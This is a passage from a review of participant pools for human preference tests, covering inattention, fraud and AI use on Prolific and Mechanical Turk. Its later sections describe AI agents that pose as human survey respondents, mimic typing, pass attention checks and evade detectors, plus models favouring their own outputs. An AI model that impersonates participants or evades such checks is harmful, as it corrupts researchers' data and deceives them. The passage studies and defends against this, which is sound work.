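| IP-Adapter | 88.7% |
| StyleAligned | 88.7% |
| InstantStyle | 90.7% |
| ViPer | 97.3% |

Mo and colleagues report that the margins were wider on Prolific than among the experts. Random clicking can't explain this, because it would have pulled the Prolific results towards 50%. The researchers think ordinary participants judged quickly by obvious features such as colour and style, while the experts considered more than that. That is plausible, since a specialist who notices a clumsy composition in PrefGen's image might vote for a rival with duller colours. But the study didn't measure what either group looked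 at. If the explanation is right, the experts' narrower margins don't mean they are better judges of what the public will like.

The agreement between the groups is also limited evidence that they have similar tastes, because participants judged whether an image fitted someone else's taste, not which one they liked. When the examples are full of green, painterly landscapes, a designer and a casual viewer can both pick the greener, more painterly picture, even if their own tastes are very different.

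In another test in the same paper, ten experts saw images that a user had liked and disliked, then guessed which of two further images that user had preferred. They were right 98.7% of the time for simulated users, whose tastes the researchers had defined as lists of visual features, but only 57.6% of the time for real people. A panel of designers may be useful for finding faults in images, but it is a poor substitute for asking the intended audience what they prefer.

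### Does the task matter more than the pool?

Mechanical Turk workers often missed the difference between human and GPT-2 stories but consistently put photographs ahead of generated pictures. This could be because participants can rate a long text without reading it, while a glance may be enough to judge an image.

The timings from the story experiment support the first half of this explanation. Reading a story takes roughly half a minute, and workers then had to answer four questions about it. Yet on average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on the whole task. This wasn't visible in Mechanical Turk's records because they counted the time a task was open. One worker appeared to spend six minutes on each story, but the actual median was 13 seconds.

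When Karpinska and colleagues removed the fast workers from one day's ratings, the average coherence of the human stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. Relevance hardly changed. A reader can judge grammar from a sentence or two, which is consistent with workers and teachers agreeing that there was no real difference in grammar between the human and GPT-2 stories.

Even when stricter filters required at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate, 35% of the ratings came from fast workers. The Mechanical Turk workers in the 2020 gesture experiment met almost the same requirements, and all of them passed the explicit attention checks. It could have helped that they were watching ten-second videos, which are harder to skip than a paragraph, or that they earned about twice the hourly rate that Karpinska and colleagues aimed for.

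Careless reading can't fully explain why crowd workers judge text poorly. After practising with examples, Clark and colleagues' workers wrote about meaning twice as often, which suggests that they were paying more attention to it, yet they still did only slightly better than chance. Participants can read carefully and still not know what to look for. Gehrmann and colleagues cite research in which crowd workers struggled to judge whether a text was useful or repeated itself, though they could rate other qualities.

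Haste can distort image ratings too. Workers in Otani and colleagues' fastest group rated the Stable Diffusion pictures more than a point higher for realism than Masters did. Checking a picture against a complicated prompt also takes some reading. In the main experiment, agreement on how well images matched their captions was 0.48 for ordinary captions but only 0.19 for DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts with long sentences, rare words and misspellings.

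Some of that drop may be due to DrawBench's lack of real photographs rather than its difficulty. The set with ordinary captions included photographs, which nearly everyone rated highly, and such easy cases raise alpha. But a third set, PartiPrompts, also had no photographs, and agreement there was 0.40. That makes difficult prompts a more likely cause of DrawBench's low figure, though the sets differed in other ways.

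The effect of the pool probably depends on the task, because the task determines how much a careless participant can distort the results, and the pool affects how many such participants there are. A direct test would have people from each pool judge short and long texts, as well as images made from simple and complicated prompts. If the main problem is that participants don't read the texts, the pools should agree on short texts and disagree more as the texts get longer, and a minimum reading time should restore agreement.

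## Are differences in attention due to the people or to being outside the lab?

Differences in attention seem to depend more on who takes part than on where they do it, although the clearest evidence comes from a memory test. Most comparisons of lab and online participants can't separate the two effects, because the groups differ in both people and setting. Uittenhove, Jeanneret and Vergauwe (2023), in *From Lab-Testing to Web-Testing in Cognitive Research*, separated them by giving students from one university the same test in the lab and online.

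### One memory test in two settings

Uittenhove and colleagues tested 255 psychology undergraduates at the University of Geneva, 300 Prolific members and 196 Mechanical Turk workers. Forty of the students came to the lab, where a researcher checked their identity, recorded their voices and waited in the next room. The other 215 students and everyone from Prolific and Mechanical Turk took the test online.

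In each of 70 trials, participants saw four letters, one after another, each in its own box. They then judged whether four sums, such as 5 + 9 = 16, were correct. Finally, a letter appeared in each box, and they pressed a key to say whether it was the one they had seen there. They were instructed to keep repeating the four letters in order throughout. In the last ten trials, they had to keep saying "mamma mia" instead, which makes it hard to rehearse the letters. The session took 30 to 45 minutes, and participants had to get at least 75% right in practice before they could start.

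The researchers then applied three quality criteria. They first removed people with anomalous results, such as many answers in under 0.4 seconds, very low accuracy or unusually long response times. Next, they removed anyone whose memory was no worse while saying "mamma mia", since people who followed the instructions should have found those trials harder. Finally, they removed anyone who did not recognise the first letter faster than the later ones, because people who rehearse a list in order normally reach its first item soonest.

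| | Students in the lab | Students online | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 215 | 300 | 196 |
| Anomalous results | 7.5% | 8.4% | 9.3% | 17.3% |
| Of those left, no worse with "mamma mia" | 0% | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42% |
| Of those left, no faster on the first letter | 5.4% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 27.7% |
| Yield (passed all three) | 87.6% | 72.6% | 71.3% | 34.7% |

Students online had a yield 15 percentage points lower than students in the lab. Mechanical Turk workers had a yield 37 points lower than Prolific members, even though both groups worked unsupervised for about the same pay. Prescreening can't explain this gap, because it should have favoured Mechanical Turk. Workers there needed an approval rate above 95% and at least 100 completed HITs, whereas any Prolific member could take part. Prolific members and online students did about equally well on every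 criterion.

With only 40 students in the lab, the true loss from testing online could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 24 points. Uittenhove and colleagues suggest recruiting 20% more people online to make up for it. *Virtual Reality Gamification of Visual Search, Response Inhibition, and Visual Short-Term Memory* reports that Segen and colleagues found very similar results in the lab and online on a scene-recognition task, but with standard errors about 10% larger online. Offsetting that takes a similar increase of about 21% more participants, since 1.1² is 1.21.

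Almost all of the loss online came from the "mamma mia" trials. In the lab, a microphone recorded whether people said the words, but at home nobody could hear them, and anyone who rehearsed the letters instead had an easier test. Preference tests rarely ask participants to do something unpleasant that the researcher can't observe, so moving one out of the lab may reduce attention less than it did here.

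The comparison between settings is imperfect because the online students received course credit, while those in the lab received either credit or 15 Swiss francs. On Mechanical Turk, Uittenhove and colleagues stopped collecting data early because the first results looked poor, which can exaggerate how poor the data are. They also accepted people from any country and knew little about the workers, so they couldn't say why the results were worse. Still, the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for the Mechanical Turk yield was 42%, below the lower bound of 66% for Prolific.

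Participants can be inattentive even when supervised. *Conducting perception research over the internet* describes a lab study in which 46% of participants missed an instruction to click a small circle instead of answering on a scale. In the gesture experiment by Jonell and colleagues, the only three people who missed an explicit attention check were in the lab.

### What online participants do instead

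People at home have many possible distractions. *Individual differences in online research* cites one online study in which all the participants had agreed to avoid distractions but only half said they were somewhere quiet, and another in which nearly a third said they were watching television.

Albert and Smilek (2023), in *Comparing attentional disengagement between Prolific and MTurk samples*, originally tested whether people concentrate harder when mistakes have worse consequences, using 80 Prolific members. So few of them reported mind wandering or multitasking that the researchers wondered whether the task or the platform was responsible, and repeated the experiment with 80 people on Mechanical Turk.

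Participants watched a series of displays, each with four shapes in a grid. At unpredictable moments, a single shape appeared, and they had to say where it had been in the previous display. The task had 80 trials and took about 25 minutes. After about a fifth of the trials, participants reported whether their minds had been wandering. At the end, the researchers asked whether they had been doing anything else, such as listening to music or using a phone, and promised not to penalise them for saying yes.

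The researchers later repeated the study with a stricter requirement and higher pay on Mechanical Turk ($8.40 instead of $6.25). The figures below are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the platforms.

| Mechanical Turk compared with Prolific | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Completed HITs required on Mechanical Turk | More than 100 | More than 1,000 |
| Odds of a correct answer | 0.05 | 0.38 |
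| Odds of mind wandering | 4.4 | No significant difference |
| Odds of multitasking with media | 19.8 | 5.3 |

If a typical Prolific member answers 90% of trials correctly (odds of nine to one), an odds ratio of 0.05 would put a typical Mechanical Turk worker at 31%, and a ratio of 0.38 would put them at 77%. The accuracy gap narrowed significantly in the second experiment, but the researchers changed both the pay and the requirement, so either could be the reason.

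Prolific lets researchers withhold payment from people who fail attention checks, and Albert and Smilek think this may make its members reluctant to admit being distracted. Such underreporting could inflate the differences in mind wandering and multitasking, but it can't explain the difference in accuracy, which wasn't self-reported.

The answer to the original question also depended on the platform. In the first experiment, Mechanical Turk workers were more accurate when they were likely to lose points for errors, while Prolific members were not. Perhaps people who are already concentrating have little room to improve. In the second experiment, Mechanical Turk workers did not show the effect either.

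Other cognitive tests have found smaller gaps. Albert and Smilek cite a study by Rioja and colleagues that found no significant difference between Prolific and Mechanical Turk on an easier task lasting about ten minutes. Cohen and colleagues found that middle-aged Prolific members did better than Mechanical Turk workers only on vocabulary. Short, undemanding tasks may give people less reason to lose focus, which would help tests with ten-second clips.

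### Survey answers from five sources

The survey by Douglas and colleagues also measured quality. Besides Prolific, Mechanical Turk and the student pool, it included a Qualtrics panel and CloudResearch's approved Mechanical Turk workers.

Participants counted as high-quality if they failed at most one of five attention checks and met several other conditions, such as taking at least three minutes and saying at the end that the researchers should use their data. Admitting to careless answers didn't affect their pay. Midway through, everyone watched one of three 75-second videos about sustainability, and later had to pick out its description. They also answered a question about green energy twice, 21 questions apart.

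| | Prolific | CloudResearch | Qualtrics | Student pool | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality participants | 68% | 62% | 53% | 53% | 26% |
| Recalled a colour named in the consent form | 99% | 96% | 94% | 93% | 76% |
| Recognised the video they had been shown | 83% | 82% | 75% | 73% | 52% |
| Said their own data were good | 86% | 80% | 85% | 77% | 54% |
| Correlation between the two green-energy answers | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

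The first row measures more than attention, because Douglas and colleagues also required paid participants to have a unique location, and only 53% of those on Mechanical Turk did. Answering the video question is closer to what participants do in a preference test, and the gap on that question is narrower but still large.

CloudResearch's approved workers did nearly as well as Prolific members, which suggests that the problem was not Mechanical Turk workers in general. The approved workers had also taken the most surveys of any group, so experience alone doesn't make people careless.

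The students took the survey online and did somewhat worse than Prolific members. Some of the difference may be because Douglas and colleagues admitted only experienced Prolific members with high approval rates. In Geneva, the two groups were almost identical. Unsupervised students were not more attentive than Prolific members in either study, so part of the good data that labs get from students may be due to supervision rather than to the students themselves.

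Douglas and colleagues had no connection with any of the platforms. *Data Quality of Platforms and Panels for Online Behavioral Research* (Peer, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) reported that Prolific's data were better than its competitors', but three of the paper's five authors worked at Prolific, including co-founder Ekaterina Damer.

Litman, Moss and colleagues at CloudResearch soon pointed out, in *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021), that the study had turned off CloudResearch's recommended quality filters, some of which are on by default, without disclosing it. When they repeated the study with the filters on, CloudResearch did better than Prolific. The Prolific team then republished its work with a second study that used the filters.

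At the start of this dispute, each company's researchers found that their own participants were the best. The independent comparison put Prolific slightly ahead, at 68% to 62%, but the difference was no longer significant once Douglas and colleagues controlled for demographics. Unfiltered Mechanical Turk also did badly in the independent comparison, so the dispute doesn't affect its ranking.

### Phones, distractions and the decline of Mechanical Turk

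Some online participants sit at a desk, while others answer on a phone with the television on. Esch, Mylonopoulos and Theoharakis (2025), in *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, tested how much this matters. In February 2024, they gave the same survey to about 400 people from each of four sources: Mechanical Turk, Prolific, a Qualtrics panel and Pollfish, a service that reaches people through phone apps. They required only that participants live in the US.

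Each person received an attention score from 0 to 15. Prolific members averaged 14.3 on both phones and computers. The average was 13.0 on both Pollfish and Qualtrics, where about three quarters of people used mobile devices, and 7.4 on Mechanical Turk, where almost nobody did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size was 0.43 for the platform, 0.017 for the distractions people reported, and 0.001 for the device.

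This supports the finding from Geneva that the people matter more than the setting. The evidence is weaker because participants chose their own devices and reported their own distractions. It also covers only attention, not whether people can see small faults on a phone.

Most of the difference on Mechanical Turk came from an infrequency scale, a set of 11 statements that attentive people nearly all answer the same way. 94.9% of Mechanical Turk participants failed it, compared with 2.8% on Prolific, 9.1% on Qualtrics and 14.0% on Pollfish. Yet most workers who failed the scale had passed at least two of three ordinary attention checks. Esch and colleagues suspect that these workers recognised the checks but thought the scale was just another questionnaire.

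The Mechanical Turk workers did better than the Pollfish and Qualtrics groups on three trick questions whose obvious answers are wrong, so evidently they could reason carefully when they wanted to, or they knew where to find the answers. Nearly half of them said they had recently taken part in a similar study, compared with 12% on Prolific.

In January 2021, three years earlier, Esch and colleagues ran a similar survey in which Mechanical Turk workers still passed about as many attention checks as Prolific members. The workers' answers to six related questions about whether they enjoy thinking were also very consistent, with a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. By 2024, the reliability had fallen to 0.07, meaning that the answers were almost unrelated. The earlier survey had no infrequency scale, so it may have missed some careless workers, but a fall this large is hard to explain without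 a real decline in attention.

In *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, Shimoni and Axelrod (2025) found out more about what careless workers were doing. In 2024, they gave more than 1,300 workers a short questionnaire in which each item appeared twice, in different words. They also included simple sums and absurd statements, such as that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad.

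In the main experiment, at least 90% of workers with Amazon's Master status passed all of these checks, but fewer than 20% of other workers did. Requiring a 95% approval rate made almost no difference, but Shimoni and Axelrod set no minimum number of HITs, so this filter would also have admitted newcomers. The correlation between a worker's two sets of answers averaged about 0.7 for Masters and 0.11 for workers admitted without any requirement. Hardly anyone failed the simple sums, probably because they stood out from the other questions. Many workers without Master status straightlined, giving much the same answer to every question.

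### What random answers do to a preference test

The effect of inattention on a preference test depends on how inattentive people choose. The simplest case is that they choose at random. Let p be the share of attentive answers that favour output A, and f the share of all answers that are random. Without ties, half of the random answers go to A, so the expected result is:

observed preference = (1 − f) × p + f/2

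If 70% of attentive answers favour A and 40% of all answers are random, A receives 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.62 of all answers. A still wins, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 12, or 60% of its true size. Detecting the smaller lead takes about 2.8 times (1/0.6²) as many judgements. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of independent judgements needed rises from 49 to roughly 136.

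The formula gives the same result whether 40% of people always click at random or everyone does so 40% of the time. An attention check can remove people who always click at random, but if everyone's attention lapses now and then, excluding those who happen to fail a check also removes a lot of good answers.

Douglas and colleagues' video question allows a rough estimate of f. Participants chose from three descriptions, so someone who hadn't watched the video had a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. If everyone who watched it remembered it, the share of guessers was 1.5 times the share of wrong answers. The table applies this estimate to an invented preference test in which 70% of attentive people prefer A.

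| | Wrong about the video | Estimated guessers | Expected vote for A | Judgements needed, relative to no guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 17% | 25% | 65% | 1.8 times |
| CloudResearch | 18% | 27% | 65% | 1.9 times |
| Qualtrics | 25% | 38% | 62% | 2.6 times |
| Student pool | 27% | 41% | 62% | 2.8 times |
| Mechanical Turk | 48% | 72% | 56% | 12 times |

These estimates of guessing are probably too high for a preference test. Some people must have watched the video and forgotten it, and a video is easier to ignore in the middle of a long survey than when it is the main part of the task. The ranking of the sources is more informative than the exact figures.

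A researcher who knew f could reverse the formula and recover the true preference:

p = (observed preference − f/2) / (1 − f)

With an observed preference of 62% and f of 40%, the correction gives 70%. But f is never known exactly, and a guess of 30% would give 67%. The correction also can't restore lost precision, because it multiplies the margin of error along with the lead.

### When careless answers aren't random

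Some people click the same side every time. If the software randomly swaps outputs A and B, this does no more harm than random clicking, since A is on the left about half the time. But if A is always on the left, these people can reverse the result. Suppose 40% of participants always click left, and only 40% of the rest prefer A. A then gets 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 64% of the votes and appears to win.

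Swapping sides doesn't help when careless people share a shortcut that depends on the outputs themselves. The Mechanical Turk workers whom Naderi and Cutler caught judging videos by file size are one example. Others might choose the louder voice or the longer text. If q is the chance that the shortcut favours A, the formula becomes:

observed preference = (1 − f) × p + f × q

Random clicking is the special case where q, the probability that a shortcut selects A, is one half. Suppose again that 70% of attentive people prefer A and that 40% of participants use a shortcut, but that the shortcut selects A only 10% of the time. A's expected share of the vote is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%, so B is expected to win even though most attentive people prefer A.

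In a rating test, a person who straightlines, for example by giving every clip a 4 out of 5, adds nothing to the difference between two systems. If 40% of listeners do this, the average gap shrinks to 60% of its true size, but the systems' order stays the same. In a preference test that allows ties, a straightliner might choose "no difference" every time, so the researcher would overestimate how similar the outputs are.

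Careless answers can also create false correlations. Douglas and colleagues cite research in which careless answers strengthened correlations or even changed their direction. Suppose attentive people rarely use chatbots and rarely prefer output B, while careless people answer near the middle on both questions. Chatbot use and a preference for B would then appear correlated, even if the two were unrelated among attentive people.

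### Can the pools differ in attention and still agree?

Mechanical Turk participants could be inattentive and still produce much of the agreement seen in the preference tests, because random answers weaken a preference without reversing it. But their inattention is inferred from a memory test, a test of concentration and surveys, and people may behave differently when they only have to compare two short clips.

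Jonell and colleagues strictly screened the Mechanical Turk workers in their gesture experiment, so random answers were probably much rarer among them than among the workers in the later surveys. The screened workers' agreement with the other pools is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary Mechanical Turk sample would also agree.

Random noise in the ratings explains the speech results less well. In the test by Lechler and colleagues, it could have left the codecs in the right order, but it would have pulled the Mechanical Turk scores towards the middle of the scale, not the top. Straightlining with high scores is a better explanation, or the workers may have found the faults hard to hear.

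Chiang and colleagues found that the gap between synthetic voices was only about a fifth as large on Mechanical Turk as on Prolific. If careless ratings were the only cause, about 80% of the Mechanical Turk ratings would have to be unrelated to the clips, even if every Prolific rating was careful. That is not far above the 72% estimated from the video question.

The more alike two systems are, the less a researcher can rely on the pools agreeing. If 55% of attentive people prefer one system, detecting that preference takes roughly 800 independent judgements when nobody answers at random, about 2,200 when 40% of the answers are random, and nearly 10,000 when 72% are. A study of typical size in the least attentive pool would probably find no significant difference.

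## How common are false identities and AI-written answers?

Three studies published in 2026 looked for AI answers on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged from at most 1% to 8% of participants on Prolific, and from 11% to 84% on Mechanical Turk. The ranges are wide largely because the researchers counted different things. One team counted people who seemed to paste a chatbot's text into their written answers. The other two looked mainly for AI agents, which are programs that operate a web browser and can complete a whole survey. Participants in preference tests usually only have to click, so agents are a bigger problem there than pasted text.

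### One survey on both platforms

The highest figure comes from *A Penny for Your Prompts*, by Zane Xu and Nathan Malkin. In July and August 2025, they gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk. All participants lived in the US and had an approval rate above 98%, and the Mechanical Turk workers also had at least 100 approved HITs. Some questions were multiple choice and others were open-ended. The survey page recorded typing, copying, pasting and switching between browser tabs.

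Xu and Malkin looked through all the records by hand, then settled on a few signals of AI use. They flagged participants who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something into every open question, or admitted at the end that they had used AI. They flagged 4 of the 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of the 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%).

Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm that any given answer came from a chatbot. Their signals would flag someone who drafts answers in a word processor but miss someone who retypes a chatbot's answer. They derived the signals from the same responses they then counted, so these data can't show how accurate the signals are.

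The samples were also small, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 3% to 19% for Prolific and 71% to 91% for Mechanical Turk. The exact percentages are uncertain, but sampling error can't explain the gap between the platforms. Xu and Malkin ran two more versions of the survey on Prolific. They flagged one of 50 people in a ten-minute version and none of 50 in a version that asked people not to use AI. Neither result differed significantly from the original 8%. Across all three versions, they flagged 5 of 150 people, or about 3%.

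The researchers blocked copy and paste for another 51 Mechanical Turk workers. By their estimate, at least 27.5% may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

The flagged participants' answers to six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions also differed significantly from other people's, and only 67% of them passed a reading check that 91% of the others passed. Chatbots answer that check correctly, so Xu and Malkin suspect that many of the flagged participants used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. However, 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, compared with 8 of the 153 others. Comparing the two groups is therefore almost the same as comparing the two platforms, and we can't conclude from it that using AI changed how anyone answered these questions.

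### False identities and locations

Xu and Malkin found that 20 of the 49 Mechanical Turk workers (40.8%) had internet addresses closely related to another worker's, while no Prolific participants did. Related addresses can belong to one person with several accounts, a group working together, or strangers on the same network.

The difference matters a lot for a small study. If the 20 workers were ten people who each gave the same answers twice, the 49 responses would be about as informative as 35 independent ones. If one person controlled all 20 accounts and always gave the same answers, the 49 responses would be about as informative as six independent ones.

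Some of what looks like automation is fraud by people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Litman, of CloudResearch, said that apparent bots had turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little or no English. He also found Facebook posts by people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker IDs. A buyer would presumably get the account's approval rate too, which would help explain why approval filters kept out so little bad data. A remote desktop could also hide the buyer's real location.

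### Older estimates of AI-written text

In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers on a text-summarising task used a language model (cited in Xu and Malkin). Summarising is especially easy to do with a chatbot, so the estimate is weak evidence about other kinds of study.

Estimates for Prolific also vary widely. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla et al., 2026) reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. This is an upper bound on AI-written answers, since people also copy text for other reasons.

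Programs for detecting AI writing are no more dependable. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked several language models whether survey answers were AI-generated. The table shows the share of answers that two of the models flagged.

| Survey | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Four surveys from 2021, before ChatGPT (average) | 6% | 42% |
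| Mechanical Turk, July 2023 | 49% | 32% |
| Prolific, March 2024 | 18% | 62% |
| Mechanical Turk, June 2024 | 25% | 67% |

The flags in the first row are almost certainly false alarms, because hardly anyone had access to AI writing tools in 2021. The choice of detector also changes which platform looks worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged far fewer answers as AI-written in the Prolific survey than in the 2023 Mechanical Turk survey, but GPT-4 flagged almost twice as many in the Prolific survey. People are more accurate than these detectors, but not accurate enough to settle individual cases. In Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024), *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, human judges correctly identified who had written a text 76% of the time.

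Researchers' own experience is at best a rough guide to how common AI-written answers are. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use. The others may have had none in their data or may have missed it. Of those 44, 64% named unusually fast completion as a warning sign, but the participants whom Xu and Malkin flagged were, if anything, slower than the rest. Six of the 44 had kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

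### Two audits of AI agents

In 2026, two teams tried to measure how many participants were AI agents. Researchers at five universities ran the first audit, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The second was *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026). Prolific paid for the second audit, supplied its detector and employs two of its researchers, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026).

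| | Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Gordon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 893 on seven platforms | 5,200 on ten platforms |
| Flagged on Prolific | 6.0% | 1% or less |
| Flagged on Mechanical Turk | 41% | 11% to 16% |
| Known humans wrongly flagged | 5 of 211 (2.4%) | 0 of 124 |
| Can outsiders inspect the detector? | Yes | No |

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tried 12 tests on people they met in person and on several AI agents. They kept the five that people rarely failed and agents often failed. These included checks for unnatural typing and for following hidden instructions that only software would read. They flagged a response as possibly AI-generated if it failed any of the five.

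In the Prolific group, 6.0% failed the tests, but so did 2.4% of real people. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of humans, about 3.7% of the Prolific participants were agents. The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, so the true share could be anything from zero to about 7%. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the audits of Prolific as finding about 4% agents, and possibly less than 1%. That summary is reasonable as long as readers don't take the 4% as a count of confirmed agents.

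The gap between the audits' Mechanical Turk figures is harder to explain. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' tests could also catch people who pasted text or looked up answers, which would raise their figure. That team also recruited its Mechanical Turk workers through CloudResearch, and the other team required high approval ratings.

Gordon thinks the flagged responses probably came from simple scripts of a kind that has existed for decades, rather than from modern AI. He told Retraction Watch that the responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots that his team ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

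Prolific benefits from reporting a low figure for its own members, and Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, objects that nobody outside the company can test its detector. But Prolific had the lowest rate of the seven platforms in the university-run audit, so its good ranking doesn't depend on the company's own study. Gordon and colleagues also found that differences in how carefully people answered had several times the effect of agents or AI-assisted writing.

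### Could better agents escape detection?

Much of the worry about agents comes from Westwood (2025), *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. Westwood built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini and had it imitate a made-up person with a given age, education, income and home state. The agent remembered its earlier answers to stay consistent, and it simulated human typing and mouse movements. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reports that the agent cost five cents a survey, while a person would typically earn $1.50 for completing one.

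Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that this demonstration shows less than it seems to. They distinguish a person who gets help from AI, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that maintains its own account on a platform. Westwood demonstrated only the second. The third would also have to build a believable history and avoid the platform's checks on accounts and devices. They also complain that others can't reproduce the result because he withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

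The critics' distinction is useful, but the second case is enough to contaminate a study. A Prolific member could verify their account with a genuine passport and then give their survey links to an AI agent. The critics' argument does suggest that one person is less likely to do this with hundreds of accounts.

To test how hard it is to evade detection, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues invited independent experts to build agents that could pass as human. Their tests caught every completed run by the six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey. A seventh agent, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, evaded detection every time. However, it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Cheaper models could make such agents profitable, so a low rate in 2026 doesn't guarantee a low rate in later years.

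### What Prolific does about it

Prolific checks members' identities and keeps long-term records of their accounts and devices. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues examined the enrolment procedures of the platforms with low failure rates, including Prolific, and concluded that these procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once.

Researchers can add two further checks to a study, one for AI-written text and one for agents. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* describes trials that also used visual illusions, mouse tracking and paired questions to tell people from agents. According to Bradley's *AI agent debate* (2026), Prolific refunds twice the cost of a response if the agent check finds that it came from an agent. The refund applies only to detected agents, so it doesn't show how many go undetected.

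An identity check also can't stop a genuine member from asking a chatbot for help. Xu and Malkin add that researchers have to report suspected AI use through Prolific's support service and follow complicated rules on rejecting work, which probably means many cases go unreported.

### What this means for preference tests

All the percentages above come from surveys, so they may not hold for preference tests. The 83.7% in particular is a poor guide to how many Mechanical Turk workers would have used AI to choose between outputs, because asking a chatbot which of two clips looks better takes longer than clicking, whereas pasting its answer to a written question saves typing.

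There is some direct evidence that suspect responses can shift the average on a question answered by clicking rather than writing. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among in-person participants. After they removed the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. This question is an extreme case, though, because people who use AI in surveys presumably object to it less.

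Evidence of AI agents taking part in tasks that involve no writing is much weaker. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) ran a reaction-time experiment with 39 Prolific members and suspected that several were bots. Human reaction times normally include some very slow responses, and consecutive times tend to be similar. The suspected bots' times lacked some of these features. Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual reaction times don't imply bots. The original team accepted in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that their evidence did not establish that bots had taken part, but they still consider such experiments vulnerable.

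How well an agent could imitate a careful participant depends on what it has to judge. Westwood's agent transcribed speech and looked at one still frame for every three seconds of video. It would get nearly identical transcripts from two synthetic voices reading the same sentence, and it would miss most jerky gestures. Newer models can process sound and video directly, so these limits protect studies less than they did. Milkin and colleagues have already used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify gestures in video clips. Comparisons of chatbot answers have never had this protection, because language models are best at reading text.

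An agent that can perceive the outputs may do more harm than one that guesses, because many copies of a model could share the same bias. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that the models preferred their own output to better human work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). If agents did the same in a preference test, they would all push the result in one direction.

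Suppose A is a human-written text, B comes from the model that the agents run on, and the agents choose A only 10% of the time. The table uses the audits' figures as the share of votes from agents. This is a worst case, because some flagged participants were probably people or simple scripts.

| Share of votes from agents | Source of the share | Expected vote for A if 70% of people prefer it | Expected vote for A if 55% of people prefer it |
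|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Gordon and colleagues, Prolific | 69% | 55% |
| 4% | Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, Prolific, after correction | 68% | 53% |
| 16% | Gordon and colleagues, Mechanical Turk | 60% | 48% |
| 41% | Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, Mechanical Turk | 45% | 37% |

At the rates estimated for Prolific, a bias this strong could reverse a result only if fewer than about 52% of people prefer A, but at the highest Mechanical Turk rate, it could reverse a clear preference.

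Researchers could add visual questions that are easy for people but hard for AI models. In *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research*, such questions caught 97.1% of 526 agents, while ordinary attention checks caught 2.3%. The visual questions also flagged 4.1% of 1,007 Prolific members. They would fit into a test of images or video, but they depend on weaknesses that developers may fix.

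### What in-person testing rules out

A researcher who meets each participant and supplies the computer can be confident that a real person, not an AI agent, is answering and that nobody takes part twice unnoticed. Participants also behave differently in person. Xu and Malkin saw none of the 88 students in their in-person pilot browse other websites, which their online participants often did.

Meeting participants in person doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, and they could still consult a chatbot on their phones if the researcher leaves the room. The protection also applies only to people who come to the lab. A student who takes the same test at home can give the link to an AI agent as easily as a Prolific member can, and a university login doesn't show whether the student is the one choosing between the two clips.

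## What does each pool cost, and does pay change the data?

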